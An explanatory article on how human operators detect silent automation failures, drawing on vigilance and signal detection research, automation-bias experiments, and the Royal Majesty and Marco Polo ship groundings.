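# How human operators notice AI failures when the output still looks normal

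## What a silent failure is and what it takes to notice one

Autopilots fly aircraft, automatic controllers run chemical plants, and AI systems write reports and computer code. In each case, a human operator is responsible for supervising the system and stepping in when it fails. Operators can do this only if they notice the failure. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of noticing since the Second World War, first in radar crews, later in pilots and plant staff, and now in people who supervise AI.

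In a silent failure, the visible output still looks plausible and no alarm or error message reveals the fault. Suppose an oven's thermostat has drifted, so that the panel shows the 180 degrees the cook set while the inside is at 150. The light is on and the fan turns as usual. A visible failure, by contrast, produces an error, an alarm or an obviously wrong result, as when an oven stays cold and flashes an error code. "Silent" describes only the output, and there may be evidence of the fault elsewhere, such as a pale cake or the reading on a separate thermometer.

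In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects. For example, when a tank leaks, its controller can hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. An operator watching the level sees nothing wrong until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge wanted such controllers to monitor for unusual movements like the valve's as well. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously" because a gradual decline is hard to spot. For the same reason, she thought computers should not be modelled on the "graceful degradation" that engineers had praised in people, whose performance declines gradually rather than collapsing.

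### From evidence to action

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, reports that Curry and Gai (1976) divided the response to a system failure into detection, identification and corrective action. For silent failures, it helps to use four stages instead. Evidence of the failure has to exist where the operator could find it, and the operator has to look at it, recognise what it means, and act. The cook with the bad thermostat can fail at any of the last three stages, by never opening the oven door, by seeing the pale cake and blaming the recipe, or by suspecting the oven and serving the cake anyway.

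In flight-simulator experiments, pilots' ability to notice an autopilot failure depended on what the failure looked like. Vreuls and colleagues, in a 1968 study that Gawron summarises, made autopilots fail during final approaches. In some runs the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and in others it pushed the aircraft off course at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped, about 18 percent, but only 5 of 216 in which it caused a drift. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. A likely reason is that the aircraft stays roughly on course for a while after the autopilot stops, so the instrument readings change little. A caution light reduced the number of missed failures. Some pilots noticed a failure but identified the wrong axis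 of control or disengaged the wrong one.

Delays are longer when the fault is in the instrument itself. Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots in 1997. The pilots responded to a runaway roll, in which the aircraft banks sharply, within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, drifted slowly, they took 12.7 to 263 seconds. Delays in ordinary flight could well be longer, because a single simulator session presents failures that a pilot might not meet in years of flying.

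### Ability and willingness to object

An operator may miss a failure because the faulty output looks no different from sound output, or because they feel some suspicion but want stronger grounds before objecting. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the method. Each output looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some sound ones. The operator objects whenever an output looks suspicious enough to pass a threshold, called the criterion.

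Suppose two operators each check the same 1,000 reports from an automated system, and 100 of the reports contain an error.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged (hits) | 93 | 69 |
| Faulty reports passed (misses) | 7 | 31 |
| Sound reports flagged (false alarms) | 278 | 60 |
| Sound reports passed | 622 | 840 |
| Hit rate | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| False alarm rate | 0.31 | 0.07 |
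| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Criterion, c | −0.49 | +0.50 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty reports that the operator flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound reports that the operator flags. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the operator's average impression of faulty reports and that of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.93 becomes 1.48. For Operator A, d′ = 1.48 − (−0.50) = 1.98. A d′ of zero would mean that the operator could not tell faulty reports from sound ones. The criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, is negative when the operator is inclined to flag reports and positive when the operator is reluctant to.

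The two operators tell faulty from sound reports equally well (the gap between 1.98 and 2.00 comes from rounding to whole reports). Operator A's hit rate is much higher only because Operator B needs more evidence before objecting. Operator A also makes 278 groundless objections, which matters a good deal when colleagues have to deal with each one.

The right remedy depends on whether the problem is sensitivity or the criterion. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in the criterion, so a remedy for declining sensitivity would fail. Radiologists found that they classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they used different criteria. They were then told to read every image once with a low threshold and to re-read the positive ones with a high threshold.

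The measure is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from both kinds of case follow normal distributions of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it with yes-or-no answers. A hit rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers adjust the counts behind it before calculating. Two real failures in a career are far too few to estimate an operator's sensitivity this way, so figures for sensitivity come mostly from laboratories and from tests with known errors.

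### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more signals as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies volume *Workload Transition*, tells how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He published his Clock Test in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second, and skipped a step 12 times in every 20 minutes. Participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

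Detections fell after the first half hour and stayed low. The National Academies chapter puts the initial loss of accuracy at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. A break fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging participants to try harder, did the same for a time, but warning another group of a supposed danger period had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, attributes the message's effect to the interruption rather than the encouragement, and reports that feedback on performance also helped.

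Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets had summarised dozens of studies as showing that observers grow stricter with time, and that this often explains the whole loss of hits. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found falling sensitivity in most of them. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues objected that the fall could be an artefact: if an observer makes almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can lower only the hits, so calculated sensitivity falls even if real sensitivity has not. Others contested their reading of the literature. McCarley and Yamani used a different method in 2021 and found evidence of lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention together. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that the artefact is real but that rejecting all loss of sensitivity goes too far.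 The evidence is strongest for the shift towards strictness. One explanation is that observers at first overestimate how many signals will come, then adjust their answers to the true number. If so, an operator whose system rarely fails learns to object rarely, and may have judged the frequency of failure correctly.

Anyone looking at the pointer in Mackworth's test could see it skip, and skips came 36 times an hour. The decrement therefore concerns looking, recognising and responding. The test did not cover the harder case, in which what the operator is watching looks right throughout.

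### Complacency and automation bias

Operators usually have other work to do, and how often they check the automation is partly a choice. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, 2019) found that most definitions share three elements, in which a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Many experiments infer complacency from a missed or late detection alone. Merritt and colleagues describe the objection that this is somewhat circular, because the missed failure is treated as both the effect of complacency and the proof of it. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should. Someone who checks one in fifty outputs of a system that makes one trivial mistake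 in ten thousand will miss nearly all the mistakes, but may still be dividing their time sensibly.

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes this definition from Mosier and colleagues. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not detect it, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows the system's wrong advice.

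*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested how correct and incorrect computer alerts affect prescribing errors. On a simulated system, 120 students in the last two years of medical school prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Correct alerts reduced omission errors, here undetected prescribing mistakes, by 38 to 47 percent compared with no alerts. Incorrect computer support increased them by 25 to 33 percent compared with no support, depending on task difficulty and interruptions. Students accepted false alerts in more than half of cases. The rise in omissions is the most relevant result for silent failure, because it means students missed more mistakes when the computer was wrong than when they had no computer support.

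Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats attention as central to both. It found that complacency occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention, and that it affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that language models add to the difficulty because readers put less effort into thinking of another interpretation when a recommendation is fluent.

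### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's broader argument explains why operators tend to be poorly prepared for this work. Designers who distrust operators automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks rely on skills that people develop and maintain by controlling the process themselves, which they no longer do once it is automated.

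Operators who only monitor a process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or their own misjudged action. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall well what they use often. Operators who control a plant by hand also keep an up-to-date mental picture of its state, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An operator called in suddenly has no such picture. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

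Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that nobody can keep effective visual attention on an almost unchanging display for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system is needed to detect problems. But then "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly"? Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster, and from more variables, than a person can follow. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor way to check it.

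Mackworth found that accuracy fell but did not collapse, so "impossible" overstates his result. Evidence is also mixed on whether controlling a system makes people better at noticing its failures. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people who tracked a moving target by hand detected changes in the system faster and more accurately than people who watched an automatic controller do it. Ephrath and Curry found the reverse with 15 professional pilots landing a simulator, who missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. Gawron reports that Rouse reconciled these findings by suggesting that manual control helps when it provides cues about the failure and leaves enough spare attention to use them. The pilots were landing in wind and zero visibility, which leaves little spare attention.

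Bainbridge therefore recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift or, failing that, practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She expected the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, to require the greatest investment in training. Recent writers apply her argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user may go on prompting, reviewing and approving an agent's work while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. A record of approvals would not show whether the user had checked those details carefully.

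### Evidence that does not pass through the system

When a failure is perfectly silent, faulty output looks the same as sound output, so even a skilled and attentive operator can't tell them apart from the output alone. In signal detection theory, the operator's sensitivity (d′) is zero. A more suspicious operator will flag more of the faulty outputs, but will also flag the same proportion of sound ones. To catch more failures without raising more false alarms, the operator needs information from outside the output that distinguishes the two cases.

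Such information has to be independent evidence, meaning evidence about the true state of affairs that does not pass through the system under supervision. The cook's separate thermometer qualifies, but a second display wired to the faulty thermostat does not. Bainbridge endorsed a similar proposal for control rooms, in which the main process readings would reach the operator through direct wiring and the computer would supply only the finer detail. Independent evidence can also be wrong, and it takes time to consult, so operators may not use it even when it is available.

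Five questions apply to any silent failure, whether on a ship's bridge or in a programmer's code review. What could the operator see? What evidence of the failure existed, and did any of it come from outside the system? Who noticed the failure, the operator or someone else? What cue revealed it? How long after the system failed was it discovered? The first two answers matter for judging the operator, because someone who ignored a plain contradiction and someone who had nothing to see will both be recorded as having missed the failure.

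## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston in clear weather and calm seas. Its officers believed they were 17 miles further east, in the shipping lane. The receiver that supplied the ship's position had lost contact with its satellites more than 33 hours earlier, and neither the master nor any of the three watch officers had noticed. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

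### How the ship left its track

Royal Majesty sailed at noon on 9 June. The navigator had just tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the ship's two position receivers, which agreed to within about a mile. One used GPS and the other used Loran-C, an older system that calculates a position from radio stations on land and is more accurate near the US coast.

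The GPS antenna was on the roof of the bridge, and its cable ran unprotected across a surface where people sometimes walked. At 12:52 the cable began to separate from its connector. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The NTSB worked out these times from an automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which recorded course and speed from the GPS. While the ship steered about 336°, the logger printed a constant speed of 12.7 knots and courses that alternated between 197° and 000°. It was still printing these values when the ship reached Boston.

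Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It took the ship's last known position and added the distance and direction travelled, using the speed log and gyrocompass. This calculation did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The wind blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB estimated that this was enough to create a current that would carry the ship 8 miles in a day, and the wind also pushed directly on the high superstructure. Over the voyage, the ship drifted an average of about half a mile an hour.

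Normally the autopilot would have corrected for the sideways drift by comparing the ship's reported position with the planned track and steering to close any gap. But the reported position was dead-reckoned and left out the drift, so it matched the planned track even as the ship moved away from it, and the autopilot made no correction.

### What the displays showed

When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. Its screen then continuously displayed SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. The screen was about three inches high, and *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) puts the letters at about one-sixth the size of the latitude and longitude figures on either side of them. Those figures looked the same as before. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer usually sat.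 It could trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

An electronic map laid over the console's radar screen showed the planned track and the buoys along it. The map took the ship's position from the GPS receiver. It kept showing the ship within 200 metres of its track and did not indicate that the source of the position had changed.

The receiver marked its data as "invalid" after it switched to dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any connected device would check this mark, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot and map system to do so. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a receiver to signal to the autopilot that it was using dead reckoning.

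As a safeguard, the autopilot continually made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they always agreed and the alarm did not sound. A separate alarm for straying off the track also relied on the GPS position.

Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart, but they copied it from the GPS screen. When the master visited the bridge and compared the chart with the radar map, the two matched. The radar map used the same GPS position, so they would have matched however wrong that position was. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the officers in turn took reassurance from the master, who checked the ship's progress several times and corrected nothing.

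### Evidence from outside the GPS

The Loran-C receiver, close to the GPS in the chart room, provided the most direct independent evidence of the ship's position. It gave the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because Asaf Degani calculates in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, a chapter on how the bridge equipment misled its users, that the ship was already 14 miles southwest of its route by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

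The second officer, who had the last watch, said he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. A backup consulted only after a failure can't help an officer discover that failure. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that it takes mental effort to judge an error from two sets of coordinates without plotting them. This is a fair point about small errors, but a 14-mile gap would have changed the longitude by about a quarter of a degree.

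The echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the hull, could have warned them too. Officers normally set its alarm to sound at 3 metres, but on this voyage it was still at zero, the setting they used in harbour to stop it sounding constantly. In the hour before the grounding, the ship crossed shoals with much less than 3 metres beneath it, and the NTSB estimated that a correctly set alarm might have given the second officer as much as 40 minutes' warning. He could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

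The BA buoy marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo 7 miles away. Its time, bearing and distance matched what he expected for BA, and it lined up with BA's symbol on the radar map. He was probably looking at the Asia Rip buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. The ship was also about 15 miles west-southwest of where he thought it was, so the Asia Rip buoy appeared where BA should have been.

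The chief officer's conclusion was understandable. A ship that is off course will rarely meet a buoy at the expected time and place, so the match was good evidence that the GPS was right. But a radar echo doesn't identify the buoy that produced it, and glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye as the buoy passed 1.5 miles to port at about 19:20. Ten minutes later he told the master that the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. The master did not ask whether he had seen it, and the chief officer did not mention the glare to him or to the second officer, who took over at 20:00.

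The second officer then received a series of further cues:

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights, to port | He acknowledges the reports but does nothing more |
| 20:42–20:46 | Fishing boats call a "cruise boat" by radio and give its position | No reply |
| About 21:20 | The BB buoy is due but does not appear | He later tells the master he has seen it |
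| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | He acknowledges the report but does nothing more |
| About 22:20 | The ship veers to port, then sharply to starboard | He switches to manual steering |

Fishing crews were the first to notice that something was wrong, an hour and three-quarters before the grounding. One fisherman told another in Portuguese that the ship was "very wrong". Their calls to the ship in English did not sound urgent. The position they gave was correct, but it was about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was, which would have suggested to him, if he heard it, that they were calling another ship. The NTSB could not establish whether he was listening, and considered it reasonable that he did not respond.

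The crew realized something was wrong only when the ship suddenly swerved. According to Lützhöft and Dekker, the second officer still believed he was in the traffic lane and suspected a steering problem. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The radar already in use was set to 6 miles, too short to show the island. The master ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

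### Design, procedure and attention

The NTSB attributed the accident to overreliance on automation, poor training, flawed design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the later cues.

The design failures came first, and most were in how the components worked together, though each component worked as its makers intended. The receiver labelled its data correctly, but the autopilot ignored the label. The autopilot system received data from both position receivers but used only the data from the one the crew selected, and never compared the two. The NTSB thought these weaknesses would probably have been exposed by a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through how each part could fail and what would follow.

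A company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how, and no company rule required them to compare GPS with Loran-C. The master asked for hourly plots, but these did not give the officers a second source for the ship's position. None of the officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge. They had learned the system on the job, in routine conditions, and Majesty Cruise Line had not bought the manufacturer's training.

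All the watch officers knew what SOL and DR meant, and they said they read positions from that screen every hour. The NTSB concluded that they had read the coordinates without paying attention to the letters.

Their past experience helps to explain this. The ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump and usually set off the position alarm. The crew called this "chopping". They had learned to recognise a bad GPS signal by the jumping map and the alarm, and were used to seeing SOL and DR come and go. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, which largely fixed the problem. Lützhöft and Dekker describe the belief that remained as "a stable map is a good map". This was a sensible rule for the failures the crew had seen, but the map also stayed stable when a cable broke.

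### Which cues would have looked odd at the time?

Lützhöft and Dekker accuse the NTSB of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an accident ended to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. They distinguish information that was available on the bridge from information whose meaning an officer could have seen while doing the job. In their view, the officers overlooked no warnings because, from the officers' perspective, "there were no warnings".

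This explanation is persuasive for much of the voyage. The chirp came during or soon after a busy departure. The Asia Rip buoy seemed to confirm that the ship was on course. The yellow light at 20:30 was the same colour as the lights on the traffic-lane buoys, so it could easily have matched what the crew expected to see.

The hindsight argument is less persuasive for the BB buoy. The bridge guide, posted before the voyage, told officers to call the master if a navigation mark did not appear on time. The second officer had seen the lane buoys on earlier trips, both by eye and on radar. The rules and his own experience therefore gave him reason to treat the buoy's absence as significant without knowing the outcome. He had not seen the buoy but reported that he had. He testified that he did so because the GPS showed the ship on its track and he thought the radar might have failed to detect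 the buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy meant reporting that the ship had passed its position. That may explain why he felt no alarm, but his answer also misled the master, who had been asking about the buoys to check the ship's progress.

The red lights fall somewhere in between. They came from radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lanes and not normally visible from there. An officer who had stood watches alone for only three weeks might not have known that, though he could have looked for the lights on a chart. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that lookouts report everything, so their reports carry little weight, but they offer no evidence that these lookouts had been unreliable. As long as the second officer trusted the map, he could explain away each cue separately, and he never used the cues to test the map.

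### The same failure in 2023

On 22 October 2023 the ferry Marco Polo ran aground twice off southern Sweden after its navigation system lost its GPS signal and switched to dead reckoning. This time the crew had some warning at first. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes repeated alarms over ten minutes, during a change of watch at 02:00. The crew acknowledged every alarm but took no further action. The departing officer knew that a receiver had lost its signal, but assumed that his replacement knew too. Afterwards the electronic chart showed the ship on its planned route while it drifted steadily west.

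At 05:13 the ferry struck a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. The master came to the bridge and checked the electronic chart, which showed the ship on course. Eleven minutes later the ship ran hard aground. The chart now showed it drifting in water 30 metres deep, so the master concluded that it had lost propulsion, although the engine room told him the engines were working. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) notes that measuring two distances by radar would have revealed the true position.

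A rescue coordinator on shore noticed the error instead, after the master called for assistance at 06:24. The coordinator looked up the ship's track on a separate surveillance system and told the master that the ship appeared to be on a shoal. The master replied that his electronic chart showed deep water. He accepted that the chart was wrong only after a second call, at 06:49, when the coordinator asked him to check the position on a paper chart.

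## Experiments on people watching reliable automation

In a laboratory, researchers know exactly when each failure began and what was on the screen. They can also change one condition at a time, whereas accident investigators can't repeat a voyage with a different receiver or a less busy officer. Much of the later research builds on experiments from the early 1990s in which the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues had people watch simulated engine gauges while doing two other tasks.

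### The engine gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to be an early account of the first experiment and describes the procedure more fully. The 24 participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred in one window, and in another they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. A third window showed four gauges whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle. An automatic routine was supposed to detect the shift, turn on a red light and correct the fault within four seconds.

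When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on. Participants could detect the fault only from the pointer, which was on the same screen, and they had ten seconds to press a key before the program reset the pointer. The researchers told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

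For some participants, the automated routine always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well at first, but from the second ten-minute block onwards, people with the varying routine detected significantly more of the faults the routine missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the others' stayed low. The averages usually cited for the experiment are 82 percent with varying reliability and 33 percent with constant reliability. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

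The researchers were surprised that people whose automated routine always missed seven of 16 faults monitored no better than people whose routine always missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The varying routine would have disrupted that view. However, Gawron reports a later experiment by the same laboratory in which people detected fewer failures as the automation became more reliable, so the effect of reliability itself is less settled than this result suggests.

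In the second 1993 experiment, the gauges were the only task, and detection was very efficient whether or not reliability varied. People could evidently see the shifted pointer and knew what it meant, so they missed it in the first experiment because the other tasks drew their attention away. But competing work does not explain all the misses. In a related study that Gawron summarises, people who did the same two manual tasks detected 70 percent of malfunctions when they watched the engine display without automation, and less than 40 percent when the display was automated. Pilots detected less than 60 percent.

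Even the better routine left two faults in every ten minutes, far more than most real operators would meet. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran half-hour sessions with only one failure each. People doing several tasks at once were less likely to detect the failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, which resembles the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found with much more frequent signals. Because each participant had only one failure to detect, the experiment can compare groups but can't show how good any individual was.

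### Prompts that are missing or wrong

The gauge routine corrected faults by itself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on an aid that instead announced events and told people which button to press. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They tracked a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

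Half of the students had the aid. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
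| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | None given |
| All events handled correctly (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, although the screen showed a correct reading each time.

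The aid still helped overall. Per 100 events, students using it got about 11 more ordinary events right but made about 6 errors of the new kinds, a net improvement of 5. An employer who looked only at total scores would see the improvement but not the new errors. That tradeoff may be acceptable if every event matters equally, as it did in this scoring, but it is a poor one if the events an aid misses are the most dangerous.

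On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so a belief that it was perfect does not explain why they missed events. Those who made more errors of both kinds were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks. But they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

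Professional pilots made similar errors. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment in which pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated routes on which some automated functions failed. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down, although the other engine indications were normal. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots later remembered fire indications that had never appeared, so an operator's honest account of the cues in a real accident could be wrong in the same way.

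### Looking at a reading without taking it in

The officers of the Royal Majesty read their position every hour from a screen without noticing that it also displayed the letters DR, for dead reckoning. Eye-tracking shows that experienced pilots can miss similar indicators. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight in which the automation behaved in unexpected ways. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the indicators showing the autopilot's mode, and they often failed to notice when it changed mode by itself. At other times they looked at the mode indicator but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft.

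*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study as evidence that fixating on an indication may not ensure awareness of it. A pilot can also know about something without having looked directly at it. Eye-tracking therefore shows where pilots looked, but other measures, such as what they report or do with the controls, are needed to show what they understood.

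Putting the display in the centre of the screen doesn't solve the problem either. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman put the automated engine gauges there, and participants still monitored them poorly.

### A model based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, combines these findings in a single model. In the model, an operator's tendency to rely on the system depends on personality, attitudes, and how reliable and consistent the system has been. Heavy workload or fatigue makes the operator more likely to act on this tendency. The operator then either checks fewer readings or looks at them with little attention, and gradually loses track of what the system is doing.

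Usually nothing bad happens when the operator checks less, because the automation is working. The operator learns that checking less is safe and relies on the system a little more. Experiencing a failure has the opposite effect. In this model, complacency exists before anything goes wrong, and a missed failure is only one possible result of it. The model also implies that a failure the operator never discovers feels the same as a success and strengthens the habit of not checking.

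How well people handle a failure also depends on how much of the task is automated. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to compare systems that did more of a task with systems that did less. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and tended to have a lighter workload, but they performed worse when the automation failed and knew less about the state of the system. The harm was most likely to appear once a system moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Because they summarised the results by statistical significance, their analysis is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

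In a 2000 experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, which Gawron describes, thirty maritime students diagnosed faults in a simulated ship's systems. Some used a program that made them enter the relevant values before it gave advice, and others used one that made the diagnosis automatically. The two programs gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more incorrect actions. Entering the values may have made the other students look at the evidence.

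### How often should an operator check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 for judging complacency by how often people check rather than by what they miss. An operator with several displays can't watch them all at once, so a brief failure may start and end between checks even if the operator checks at sensible intervals. An operator who checks more often than an ideal observer would is sceptical, and may be wasting effort.

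Their argument applies directly to the engine gauges, where each fault lasted ten seconds. A participant who recognised every fault they looked at, but looked only once every 30 seconds, would catch about a third of the faults, roughly the average for the constant-reliability group. Someone who looked every 12 seconds would catch about 83 percent, close to the average for the varying-reliability group. Whether 30 seconds was too long depends on how much a missed fault mattered compared with a moment of poorer tracking. The instructions, as Parasuraman and colleagues describe them, did not specify how much either mattered.

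When the costs are known, it is possible to calculate the best interval. Imagine a cold store whose controller occasionally fails while its display still shows the right temperature. Checking with a separate thermometer costs $1 of staff time, and an undetected failure spoils $100 of stock an hour. Failures happen about once in 200 hours. If someone checks every T hours, checking costs 1/T dollars an hour. A failure lasts T/2 hours on average before someone finds it, so spoiled stock costs (1/200) × 100 × T/2, or T/4 dollars an hour. The total is

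cost per hour = 1/T + T/4

The total is lowest at T = 2, where it comes to $1 an hour. Checking every hour or every four hours would cost $1.25.

If a better controller fails only once in 20,000 hours, it is a hundred times more reliable, and the operator should check it a tenth as often, every 20 hours. The operator will then discover a failure ten hours late on average, after it has spoiled $1,000 of stock. Someone investigating that loss might well call the operator complacent, even though the operator had checked at the right rate. It would make sense to shorten the delay only if checks were cheaper, for example with a second thermometer that had its own alarm.

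*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost calculation to the flight simulation and to previously published results. The best pattern of looking was the same whatever the reliability of the automation. This differs from the cold store, perhaps because a gauge fault disappears after ten seconds, so a late look catches nothing. Compared with this best pattern, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. These results support the original finding that they monitored poorly but cast doubt on complacency as the explanation.

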